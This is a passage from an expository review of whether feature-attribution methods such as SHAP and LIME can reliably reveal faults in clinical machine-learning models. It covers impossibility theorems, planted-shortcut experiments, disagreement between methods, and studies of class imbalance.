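All three models have the same average prediction and make the same prediction for a patient with a lactate of 2.0, so by completeness they must also give lactate the same attribution, +16. Slightly more lactate would raise the first model's prediction, not change the second's and lower the third's, but no rule based only on the attribution can tell the models apart. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs. Adding the same score for age and blood pressure to all three models changes their attributions by the same amounts, so their charts stay identical.

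A class is "rich enough" if it contains models like these, whose predictions can change near the patient's inputs, with compensating changes elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

The result also applies to the search for spurious signals. Suppose an auditor asks whether a model uses a code for the hospital's scanner, and answers yes whenever the code's attribution is not zero. An ignored input always gets an attribution of zero, so this rule never gives a false alarm, and its specificity is 100%. But for some models that use the code, its attribution is still zero for the patient being examined, so the worst-case sensitivity is zero, and sensitivity and specificity again add up to 100%.

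### How far the theorem reaches

The models in the table are contrived, and a worst-case theorem shows only that no guarantee exists. A safety check can still be useful without a guarantee, so a hospital needs to know how often attributions mislead on the kind of model it is likely to buy.

The theorem gives no such error rate, because it concerns only the worst models in a class. But attributions can mislead even when the model is not contrived. In the first lactate model, where risk rises linearly with lactate, every patient below 2 mmol/L gets a negative attribution, although more lactate would raise the prediction. A user who read the minus sign as meaning that more lactate lowers the prediction would be wrong for half the patients.

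The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear. In the straight-line lactate model, a patient at 3 mmol/L is 1 mmol/L above the average and gets an attribution of ten percentage points. The user can divide the attribution by the difference from the average to get the model's exact weight, ten percentage points per mmol/L. Any one patient is enough for this unless their lactate is exactly average, in which case both numbers are zero. The exception has little practical value, because a hospital with a linear model can read the weights without SHAP.

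Another defence of SHAP is that it was never meant to answer these questions. All three models in the table predict a risk 16 points above average for the patient at 2.0, and lactate accounts for all 16. The attribution correctly explains why this patient's predicted risk differs from the average. It is wrong only if someone reads it as a prediction of what would happen at a different lactate level. Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

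The defence is fair, but the theorem still applies to the safety check, which depends on how the model would behave at other input values. A developer who suspects a spurious signal wants to know whether the prediction would change without it, and a doctor who suspects a bad sample wants to know what the model would predict with the right value.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise choosing the question first and then querying the model to answer it. To find out whether the sepsis prediction depends on lactate near 2.0, an auditor holds the patient's other values fixed, changes lactate to 1.9, 2.1 and so on, and records the predictions. Three or four queries would distinguish the rising, flat and falling models in the table, which SHAP cannot do. The recorded predictions form a section of the patient's curve in an ICE plot.

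The number of predictions needed depends on how complicated the question is and how certain the auditor wants to be. Trying 100 values of each input in a model with ten inputs takes 1,000 predictions for one patient, which an ordinary computer can usually run quickly for a tabular model. SHAP does not necessarily need fewer predictions. With ten inputs there are 1,024 sets of inputs, and filling in the unknown values from 100 background patients takes about 100,000 predictions if the program uses no shortcuts.

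Direct querying can create impossible patients, just as SHAP and partial dependence plots do. Changing one input at a time also misses cases where two inputs matter only in combination. A model with 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs, and trying 100 combinations of values for each would take nearly 4.5 million predictions for one patient. Someone also has to choose the range of values to test, and a narrow range can miss an effect. For example, a model may ignore changes in lactate between 1.9 and 2.1 but respond sharply at 2.3.

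A developer can manage these difficulties. A doctor at the bedside can query the model only if the vendor lets them change an input and see the new prediction. That feature is fairly simple, and it would be more useful than a SHAP chart to the doctor with the doubtful lactate sample.

### When attributions carry guarantees

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, respond to the impossibility results by identifying which models SHAP describes reliably. Their theorem is that SHAP can answer every question about a class of models if and only if none of the models contains interactions between inputs. They use conditional averaging, which Bilodeau and colleagues' result does not cover.

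This is consistent with the table, even though a model with one input can't have interactions, because the table covers just one patient and Enouen and Liu consider SHAP values for every possible patient. If an auditor plots the attribution for lactate from 1 to 3 mmol/L, the rising, flat and falling models produce three different curves. Enouen and Liu distinguish an input whose attribution is zero for one patient from one whose attribution is zero for every patient, and think that people often confuse the two.

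Interactions cause trouble because SHAP splits them equally among the inputs involved. The smoking and COPD model shows what gets lost. With 20% smokers and 10% with COPD, a patient with both has a risk of 0.10 and attributions of 0.0452 and 0.0342. Now consider a different model with no interaction:

risk = 0.0055 + 0.0565 × smoker + 0.038 × COPD

The second model gives the same risk for this patient, the same average risk and the same two attributions as the original. But for a non-smoker with COPD, it predicts a risk of 4.35%, while the original predicts 3%. A doctor who sees only the attribution chart can't tell which model produced it.

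Enouen and Liu suggest checking SHAP by comparing the black box with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input and so has no interaction terms. If a GAM trained on the same data is as accurate as the black box, or can reproduce its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that data set. If not, they advise caution. They report that GAMs whose terms use one or two inputs often match the best models on tabular data but do much worse on images, including the bird photographs they tested.

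Reproducing the predictions is the better version of this test, because two models can be equally accurate and still treat individual patients differently. This version is still less strict than the theorem, because when inputs are correlated, conditional SHAP can mix the effects of different inputs even in a purely additive model. It treats information that two inputs share as a kind of interaction. A hospital that runs the test and finds SHAP trustworthy also has less reason to buy a black box, because the GAM it trained is readable and makes SHAP unnecessary.

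Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view with a different argument in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other patients that the prediction alone does not. By this standard, marginal SHAP is informative for decision trees with a known depth limit but not for trees of unlimited depth.

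The reason is that a patient's marginal SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the model's output for made-up patients who share at least one exact value with the real one. If the inputs are finely measured, hardly any other real patient will share one. A deep enough tree can put every other patient in a tiny region of their own and predict anything there without changing the chart. More charts do not help, because Günther and colleagues prove that the result holds for any finite number of explanations, even for additive models built from deep trees. Even 1,000 charts leave gaps between the lactate values, and such a model can still behave strangely in those gaps.

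This standard is strict because it counts only what a user can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could support conclusions that are very probable, which would satisfy most auditors. Their proof also assumes continuous inputs, but clinical tables contain many yes-or-no inputs, such as smoking, for which half the patients on a ward may share a given patient's value.

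The positive result, however, is weaker than it sounds. A boosted model of 100 trees, each six levels deep, is equivalent to a single tree of at most 600 levels, so its depth is limited. But the proof requires more patients than the tree could have distinct outputs, and it could have up to 2^600, a 181-digit number. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but far from sufficient. They still consider explanations a useful heuristic for debugging, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm, and object mainly to relying on them in high-risk decisions.

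Developers often average the size of an input's SHAP values over many patients and drop the input if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that an input can affect a model's output even when this average is exactly zero. They construct a model with two correlated inputs whose real cases all lie on a ring. The first input affects the output on the ring, but SHAP also runs the model on input combinations off the ring, and the outputs there cancel this effect in the average.

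Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately, so that an artificial patient has one person's age and another's blood pressure, and to calculate SHAP for these patients instead. If the average size of an input's SHAP values is then small, the developer can drop that input. More precisely, for a model with d inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, if this average is at most ε, some function that does not use the input matches the model with a mean squared error below d² × ε. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error.

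The bound is loose. With ten inputs and an average of 0.0001, it allows a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points. The average would have to be 0.000001 to bring the typical error down to one percentage point. The error is also an average over shuffled patients, many of whom could not exist, and it may be larger for real patients. An auditor who wants to confirm that a model does not use a scanner code can more simply change the code and see whether the predictions change.

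### Correlated inputs and retrained models

An attribution chart that describes one model correctly may not describe the next version. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously include every input, be faithful to the model and stay the same after retraining. If systolic and diastolic blood pressure carry nearly the same information, for example, training with one random seed may produce a model that relies mostly on systolic pressure, and another seed may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on diastolic. A ranking that includes both and never changes must be wrong about one of the models.

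Boosted trees exaggerate the difference in importance between two correlated inputs. Whichever input the first tree uses captures most of the signal they share, so later trees gain little from the other. In an idealised version of boosting, the ratio between the two importances is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the input used first looks more than five times as important as its near-duplicate. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

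A hospital that compares attribution charts before and after an update could therefore raise a false alarm, because the new model may be as sound as the old one even if diastolic pressure replaces systolic at the top. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting near-duplicates as tied, which in their tests cut the rate of reversals below 1%. The averaged ranking is a better guide to which inputs are useful for predicting the disease, but a worse guide to the single model the hospital is running, because a fault that arose in only that model would largely disappear in the average.

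## Tests on models with a known fault

The theorems show that attributions can mislead, but not how often they do. To measure this, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Training on ordinary clinical data doesn't provide such models, and researchers can't check a black-box model's SHAP chart by reading the model itself.

Researchers test explanations by planting a fault in a model. They add a meaningless mark to the training cases that have one particular outcome, train the model, and check that adding the same mark to other cases changes its predictions. They then know that the model is faulty and what a good explanation should show. They also train a second model on unmarked data to measure how often the explanations wrongly indicate a fault.

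A common alternative is to cover the parts of an image that a heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the prediction falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compared several ways to fill the covered areas, such as with black, and found that the resulting faithfulness scores depended on the protocol.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The main experiment of this kind is by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained neural networks to sort children's hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three signals in the images: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand data, for example, they put the tag "MGH"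 on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm the fault, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had put in another class, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class with the planted signal. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of predictions switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

They tested three types of explanation:

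- Feature attributions, in the form of heatmaps from four methods that use the network's slopes: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They did not test LIME or SHAP.
- Concept activation, using a method called TCAV. The user supplies images of a concept, such as a hospital tag or a wrist, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class's score is to that concept.
- Training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

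For the heatmaps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges across the four methods for the hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, image with the signal, against an ideal map showing only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
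| Faulty model against sound model, image without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty model against sound model, image with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row covers the easy case, in which an auditor already suspects the signal and looks at an image that contains it. The heatmaps showed the tag fairly well but failed to show the blur.

The second row concerns missed faults. An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one, and if the faulty model's heatmaps resemble a sound model's, nothing will seem wrong. Guided Backpropagation did worst, at 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their heatmaps did differ from the sound model's. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods fail to reveal an unknown signal. The scores alone don't prove this, but it seems right in practice, because an auditor has no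 sound copy of the model for comparison, and two sound models might also produce quite different heatmaps.

The third row concerns false alarms. A sound model's heatmaps of tagged images should look nothing like a faulty model's. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the sound models' heatmaps with the ideal map for a model that relies on the tag. The similarity was 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. With the Gradient method, the sound dog models matched this map slightly better than the faulty ones did (0.76 against 0.71), so an auditor who relied on those heatmaps could easily reject the wrong model. However, these scores cannot be converted into sensitivity or specificity, because they measure how similar two heatmaps are, not how often someone reaches the right verdict.

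TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. It was less prone to false alarms. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. Training-point ranking responded to all three signals, but only if the researcher started from an image that contained the signal. A common quality score for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, improved when the model was faulty.

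Finding such an image is partly luck. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry a tag, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. An auditor who already suspects the tag hardly needs a heatmap, because they can add the tag to some untagged images and count how many predictions change, as the researchers did to confirm the fault. That test also works for the blur, which the heatmaps missed.

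Spurious signals may be easier to spot in tabular data, where the feature-importance chart lists a scanner code by name. But a clinically plausible input can also carry a spurious signal. Suppose doctors measure lactate only in patients who worry them, and the software records a missing result as zero. The model may then learn from the zeros which patients the doctors were not worried about. The chart would show only that lactate is important, which any doctor would expect.

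Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The median rating of the faulty models was 4 with no explanation and 3 with heatmaps or training images, whether or not people were warned. With TCAV, it was 3 without the warning and 2 with it.

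Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty models. The explanations were still of some use to the others. The drop from 4 to 3 was statistically significant, and people who saw heatmaps without a warning still gave the sound models a 4, so they were not suspicious of every model. But a rating of 3 is noncommittal and would probably not stop a hospital from buying the model. The participants were also judging dog photographs, so we can't infer from the study how radiologists would do with X-rays.

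### Information that people may not be able to use

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judge with a second machine learning model. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes in two sets of artificial images. They then trained that second model, a classifier, to tell faulty networks from sound ones using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

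| Explanation | First image set (dSprites) | Second image set (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the second image set, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with heatmaps of images without the signal, from classes where nobody had planted it. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person, so the fault must have left traces throughout the network.

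They also criticise the similarity measure. They made ideal heatmaps and heatmaps of pure noise, and scored both. On the test for a known signal, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.00 and the noise 0.97, while the classifier's accuracy was 82% with the ideal heatmaps and 51% with the noise. This is a serious problem for the similarity scores in the hand and knee experiments, which may be high for reasons unrelated to the signal. The problem doesn't affect the ratings from the 200 participants.

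The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can contain information about a fault even if people can't see it. Cardozo and colleagues did not show the explanations to people, so they have not measured how much people miss.

Their classifier had a great advantage over an auditor because it was trained on 70 networks with the fault it was meant to detect. A hospital has one model and no labelled examples of faulty ones. A developer could plant likely faults in copies of its own model and train a detector on them, which seems worth trying. But the published accuracies are for detectors trained and tested on the same signal, and a real fault may be one that nobody thought to plant.

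In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) report a test on chest X-rays that is more favourable to SHAP. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. The AUC rose with the share of positive images that were marked, and came close to 1 when all of them were. The test images had the same marks, so an ordinary performance test would have given the worst models the highest scores.

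They then measured how much of the signal fell within the top 10% of pixels in each explanation. SHAP did best of the five post hoc methods, highlighting the tag extremely well but the lines poorly. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model used the signal. Attri-Net, a network designed to be readable, had the best balance and was the only method to mark the lines in a form people could interpret.

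Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP can reliably identify this sort of fault. But they scored it using the known position of the signal, and only on images where the signal had changed the prediction, so this is again the easy case. The results suggest that an auditor who already suspects a fault should prefer SHAP to Guided Backpropagation. They don't suggest that SHAP would help an auditor notice a fault they didn't suspect.

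### Disagreement and instability on a fixed model

If two methods give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, an auditor has to decide which to believe. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They applied LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models for criminal risk, credit risk, news topics and photographs, none of which used clinical data. They compared the inputs each method ranked highest, the order of those inputs, and whether each input raised or lowered the prediction.

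For a neural network that predicted criminal risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger with 20 inputs than with seven, and stronger still for text, where most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with the same large patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

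The results on clinical data are no better. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when one input is shuffled. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11.

Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't show that any of them is wrong. As Sarpong and Commey argue, it is informative only if the methods calculate the same quantity with the same baseline, and in most comparisons they don't. They advise users to check first that both methods explain the same output and group the inputs in the same way. This is sensible advice for a developer, but few clinicians could follow it.

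Even specialists seem to have no good procedure for choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues asked 25 researchers and data scientists to make this choice, and about a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. This is a bad rule for a safety check because the explanation that reveals a spurious signal will often look less plausible. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that a developer can deliberately make the LIME and SHAP explanations of a biased model look harmless.

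Instability is a separate problem. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how SHAP and LIME respond when numerical inputs are grouped into bins. With five or more bins, binning changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME did. With three bins, SHAP typically shifted about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking, but the top never changed. A doctor who looks only at the three strongest inputs may therefore be fairly safe from this kind of instability, although a fault further down the list could appear or disappear depending on the binning.

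Text is harder. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether each patient's hospital stay was longer than the median. They explained its predictions with LIME, which creates artificial cases from text by deleting words at random.

In 20 summaries, researchers removed LIME's ten highest-ranked words one at a time. The first one or two removals usually reduced the model's confidence sharply, while those after the third or fourth made little difference. LIME had therefore found the words that mattered most, but a reader of the full list would take several unimportant words seriously. The terms LIME picked most often included "no", "and", "Your", underscores and numbers.

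Miok and colleagues treat these words as a weakness of LIME, but the words may instead reflect a fault in the model. The hospital database they used replaces identifying details such as names with underscores, and a longer stay could easily produce more of them. If the model was counting underscores, LIME correctly highlighted them, and the auditor should worry about the model. Because the study didn't plant a known fault, it can't show whether the problem was in LIME or the model.

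Miok and colleagues also wrote an artificial note about a patient with chest pain and had LIME make 500 damaged copies. The model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them (17%), some of which were close to nonsense. LIME's explanation depends partly on these predictions, just as it depends partly on predictions for impossible patients in tabular data. Miok and colleagues warn that LIME's explanations vary between runs, but did not repeat the runs to measure this.

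### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have made some progress on unknown faults by automating part of the search. *RoentMod* (2025) points out that heatmaps require experts to review large sets of images by hand, while direct tests for a shortcut require the user to name it first. A program that looks for patterns across many explanations could avoid both problems.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested a program of this kind on sound recordings with five planted signals. The models learned to rely on four of them. The program clearly identified three and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for the models without a shortcut. This is much better than the heatmaps did in 2022, but four faults are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and results from sound recordings are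 weak evidence of how the program would perform on patient data.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applied a related idea to a model that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Patients have these because a doctor already thought they were ill. Nobody had planted this signal, so the finding is a strong lead but not a confirmed fault. Editing the wires out of some X-rays and rerunning the model would show whether it relies on them.

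The results are worse for single predictions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used natural errors instead of planted ones. They trained two image models on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Radiologists' consensus labels showed which predictions were wrong at the new hospitals. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false positives, so there were many errors for saliency maps to flag.

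The alarm measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a finding is probably wrong if the heatmap is concentrated elsewhere. At the original hospital, this measure separated right from wrong findings about as well as chance, with AUCs of 0.48 and 0.52. The model's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold for reporting a finding, had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the heatmap measure to an alarm based on confidence did not raise the AUC by more than about 0.01 at any site. In Hanoi, adding it made the alarm for one model worse, because the link between concentrated heatmaps and correct findings had reversed.

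The likely reason is that a confident false positive comes from something in the chest that looks like disease, so its heatmap falls in the right place too. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one model's findings cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps cut it only to 50%. Chapagai and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP on smaller samples, and neither was consistently useful. They used only one, fairly crude summary of each heatmap and did not test human readers, so a radiologist might still get more information from the heatmaps than their formula captured.

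## Studies of explanations under skewed data

Developers often deal with class imbalance by undersampling, which means discarding records of people without the disease until the two outcomes are closer in number. This changes the model and can change SHAP's background data, so the explanations may change too. Some studies measure how much the explanations change, while others test whether explanations describe the model less accurately for groups that make up a small part of the data.

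### Lung cancer in British primary care

*Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, by Rai, He and colleagues (November 2025), is the largest of these studies to use clinical data. It used the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a database of anonymised records from general practices across the UK. The data covered 2014 to 2020 and included 8,412 people with lung cancer and 1,390,070 without, so about 0.6% were cases. The inputs included age, smoking, body mass index, past illnesses such as COPD, family history of cancer, and symptoms such as cough and breathlessness.

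The researchers set aside a fifth of the people for testing. They drew training sets of equal size from the rest, with cancer cases making up 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% or the original 0.6% of each set. They trained a boosted-tree model (XGBoost), a random forest and a neural network on each set. They left most settings at their defaults because they wanted to compare explanations rather than maximize accuracy.

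They then used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions for the same 100 test patients and listed each patient's ten highest-ranked inputs. They compared every list with the one from the same type of model trained on data with 50% cases. They chose this balanced model as the reference because most published studies balance their data in some way. The scores therefore measure how much each list differs from the balanced model's, and can't show which of two lists is better.

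They used two scores:

Jaccard similarity = inputs in both lists / inputs in at least one list

Rank agreement = inputs at the same position in both lists / inputs in at least one list

Here is a made-up example with five inputs per list:

| Position | Balanced model | Model trained on the original data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Age |
| 2 | Smoking | Breathlessness |
| 3 | COPD | Smoking |
| 4 | Breathlessness | Diabetes |
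| 5 | Cough | Cough |

The lists contain six different inputs, and four of these (age, smoking, breathlessness and cough) are in both, so Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or 67%. Only age and cough have the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 2/6, or 33%.

Rank agreement is a strict measure. If a new input enters a top-ten list in first place and pushes the others down by one, the old and new lists share nine of 11 inputs, for a Jaccard similarity of 82%, but rank agreement is zero. Because unrelated lists overlap by chance, two random rankings of about 27 inputs, the number in this study, would average roughly 23% for Jaccard similarity and 2% for rank agreement.

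#### Results

The lists became less similar to the balanced model's as cancer cases became rarer, with both LIME and SHAP and for all three types of model. Similarity was generally highest for models trained on 40% cancer cases and lowest for those trained on the original data, where rank agreement was below 10% for every model. At that level, usually no more than one or two of the ten inputs kept their position.

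The AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.73. For XGBoost and the neural network, it started to fall when the share of cases reached 5%, and fell further with the original data. The random forest's AUC stayed fairly high throughout, yet its rank agreement also dropped below 10%. Rai and colleagues conclude that worse performance often accompanies changed rankings but doesn't fully account for them. An auditor therefore can't take a steady AUC as assurance that the explanations have stayed the same.

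The decline in agreement was similar for patients with and without lung cancer, even though cancer patients are the rare group. A comparison of 100 patients from each group found no statistically significant difference. With the original data, SHAP's rank agreement was below 5% for both groups.

The explanations for one patient with lung cancer also changed with the training data. LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 in the balanced XGBoost model but 0.01 in the model trained on the original data. Diabetes without end-stage complications replaced COPD among LIME's five strongest inputs. SHAP's value for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05, which moved it from second place to third. A doctor would get quite a different impression of the same patient from the two models' charts.

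#### Partial dependence plots

The partial dependence plots covered only age and smoking, two well-established risk factors. The results depended on the type of model:

| Model | Age | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, balanced data | Risk rises with age | Risk rises with heavier smoking and is highest for heavy current smokers |
| XGBoost, original data | Erratic, with rises and falls | Irregular, but still high for heavy current smokers |
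| Random forest, balanced data | Risk rises, then levels off between 70 and 80 | Higher for current than for former smokers |
| Random forest, original data | Risk still generally rises, but less clearly | Similar to the balanced model |
| Neural network, balanced data | Close to a straight upward line | Risk rises with heavier smoking, and is higher for current than for former smokers |
| Neural network, original data | Close to a straight upward line | Bell-shaped, with the highest risk for heavy former smokers |

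The height of the curves changed too. The XGBoost age curve peaked near 60% with balanced data and slightly above 1.5% with the original data.

The erratic age curve is probably the most useful finding here for a safety check. Lung cancer becomes much more common between the ages of 40 and 79, so a clinician who saw predicted risk jump up and down with age would have good reason to distrust the model. This model's AUC had also fallen, so both the plot and the performance test indicated a problem. Checking one plot isn't enough, because the neural network trained on the original data had an age curve that looked fine, and only its smoking plot looked wrong.

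#### The researchers' explanation

Rai and colleagues give a separate account for each method. If the training data contain very few cancer cases, the black box predicts "no cancer" for most of LIME's artificial patients. They say the linear model then learns about the majority class instead of what influenced the prediction for the actual patient. If the black box predicted zero for every artificial patient, every LIME coefficient would also be zero.

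SHAP computes attributions from a value function, the average prediction when only some inputs are known. Balancing the training data changes both the model and the distribution over which SHAP averages, so it changes the value function and the attributions. A model trained on skewed data also predicts lower risks for cancer patients, which leaves a smaller difference from the average prediction for SHAP to divide among the inputs. For example, if the balanced model gives a patient a risk of 80% against an average of 50%, SHAP divides 30 percentage points among the inputs. If the model trained on skewed data gives the same patient 5% against an average of 0.6%, SHAP divides only 4.4 points.

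This explains why the attributions shrink but not why their order changes, since reducing them all by the same factor would leave the ranking the same. The order can change only if the two models use the inputs differently or SHAP compares the patient with different people.

The researchers recommend using balanced models as "reference baselines" when evaluating consistency. They advise developers to compare explanations across several methods and training distributions, and to look for features that are consistently important. They acknowledge that undersampling inflates predicted risks and can harm calibration, and that they used one data set and one way of balancing it, with no independent data for validation.

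Like averaging SHAP values over retrained models, looking for consistently important features tends to hide a fault that only the installed model has.

### Changing only the data given to SHAP

Rai and colleagues retrained the models, so they couldn't separate changes in the models from changes in how SHAP explains them. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training one neural network and changing only the data they gave to SHAP.

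The network predicted death in hospital for intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The data covered 44,918 patients, 8.8% of whom died. The network's 21 inputs were age, vital signs and laboratory results, and its AUC was 0.827.

The researchers varied the share of deaths in two sets of patients, using either the original 8.8% or 50% in each. The first set was the background data. The second was the patients whose predictions SHAP explains, which they call the explanation data. This second set affects the overall ranking of inputs because the ranking depends on the average size of each input's attributions over these patients.

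A background dataset in which half the patients died has a higher average predicted risk, so SHAP measures every prediction from a higher starting point, as in the chest clinic example.

The researchers used beeswarm plots to see what changed. These plots have a row for each input, and each row has a dot for each patient. The dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's value for that input is high or low. In the row for age, the dots for older patients generally lay on the side of higher risk. The researchers labelled 14 dots, in various rows, that did not fit the general pattern.

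Balancing the background made 11 of the 14 dots fit the general pattern, and balancing the explanation data did the same for two more. The last dot represented a patient with the fourth-highest chloride level in the data. High chloride usually had a negative SHAP value, but this patient's was strongly positive. When the researchers replaced the patient's chloride level with that of a similar patient, the SHAP value became negative. They conclude that the dot was a genuine outlier, visible only after balancing had removed the noise around it.

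A tidier plot is not necessarily more faithful to the model. The network was the same throughout, and nobody knew the correct SHAP values for the 11 dots that moved. The two dots that disappeared in the second step are even weaker evidence of improvement. A patient's SHAP values depend on the model, the patient and the background data, not on which other patients are in the plot. Undersampling cut the explanation data from 8,982 patients to 1,579, so these two dots may have disappeared because their patients had been removed.

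Balancing the explanation data cut the calculation time from 17.1 minutes to 3.7. But an auditor looking for unusual predictions should explain all the patients, because a dot that doesn't fit the pattern may represent the one patient for whom the model has gone wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tested the rankings by training new networks on only the top few inputs from each and comparing their AUCs. With three inputs, the AUC was 0.733 for the original ranking and 0.747 for the balanced one. With five, the AUCs were 0.772 and 0.775, and with nine or more they never differed by more than 0.006. The original network's AUC had a 95% confidence interval from 0.814 to 0.841, so even the largest of these gains may be due to chance.

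The test also differs slightly from a test of faithfulness, because a ranking can score well by finding inputs that predict death well in a new network, even if the original network doesn't rely on them. A developer who wants a shorter list of inputs might reasonably use the balanced ranking. For an auditor, the more important result is that the ranking changed when the model had not. Lactate and heart rate moved up when the researchers balanced the background, while creatinine and haemoglobin moved down. The most and least important inputs stayed much the same, so the uncertainty mainly affects the middle of the list.

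### Stability and other ways of balancing

Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, studied the stability of explanations rather than their agreement with a balanced reference. They used data on UK home loans from 2016 to 2020, in which default is the rare outcome. As they made defaults rarer, LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable. They found similar results in two public credit data sets.

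Rai and colleagues describe the variation in that study as variation across training runs. If so, some of it comes from real differences between the retrained models rather than from the explanation methods.

*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025) extends this work to models that account for how much each borrower could cost the lender. Explanations of these models were less stable than those of ordinary models, especially when defaults were rare. Clinical models that treat a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm might have the same weakness, though this study did not test any.

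There is less evidence on whether LIME or SHAP works better on skewed clinical data. Shah, Ten Teije and Volders (2025) compared them in *Can We Trust Explanation!*, using a highly imbalanced data set about breast cancer treatment. SHAP's explanations were more faithful and more stable, and agreed better with medical guidelines. The agreement with guidelines is weak evidence in SHAP's favour, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should disagree with them.

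#### Six balancing methods

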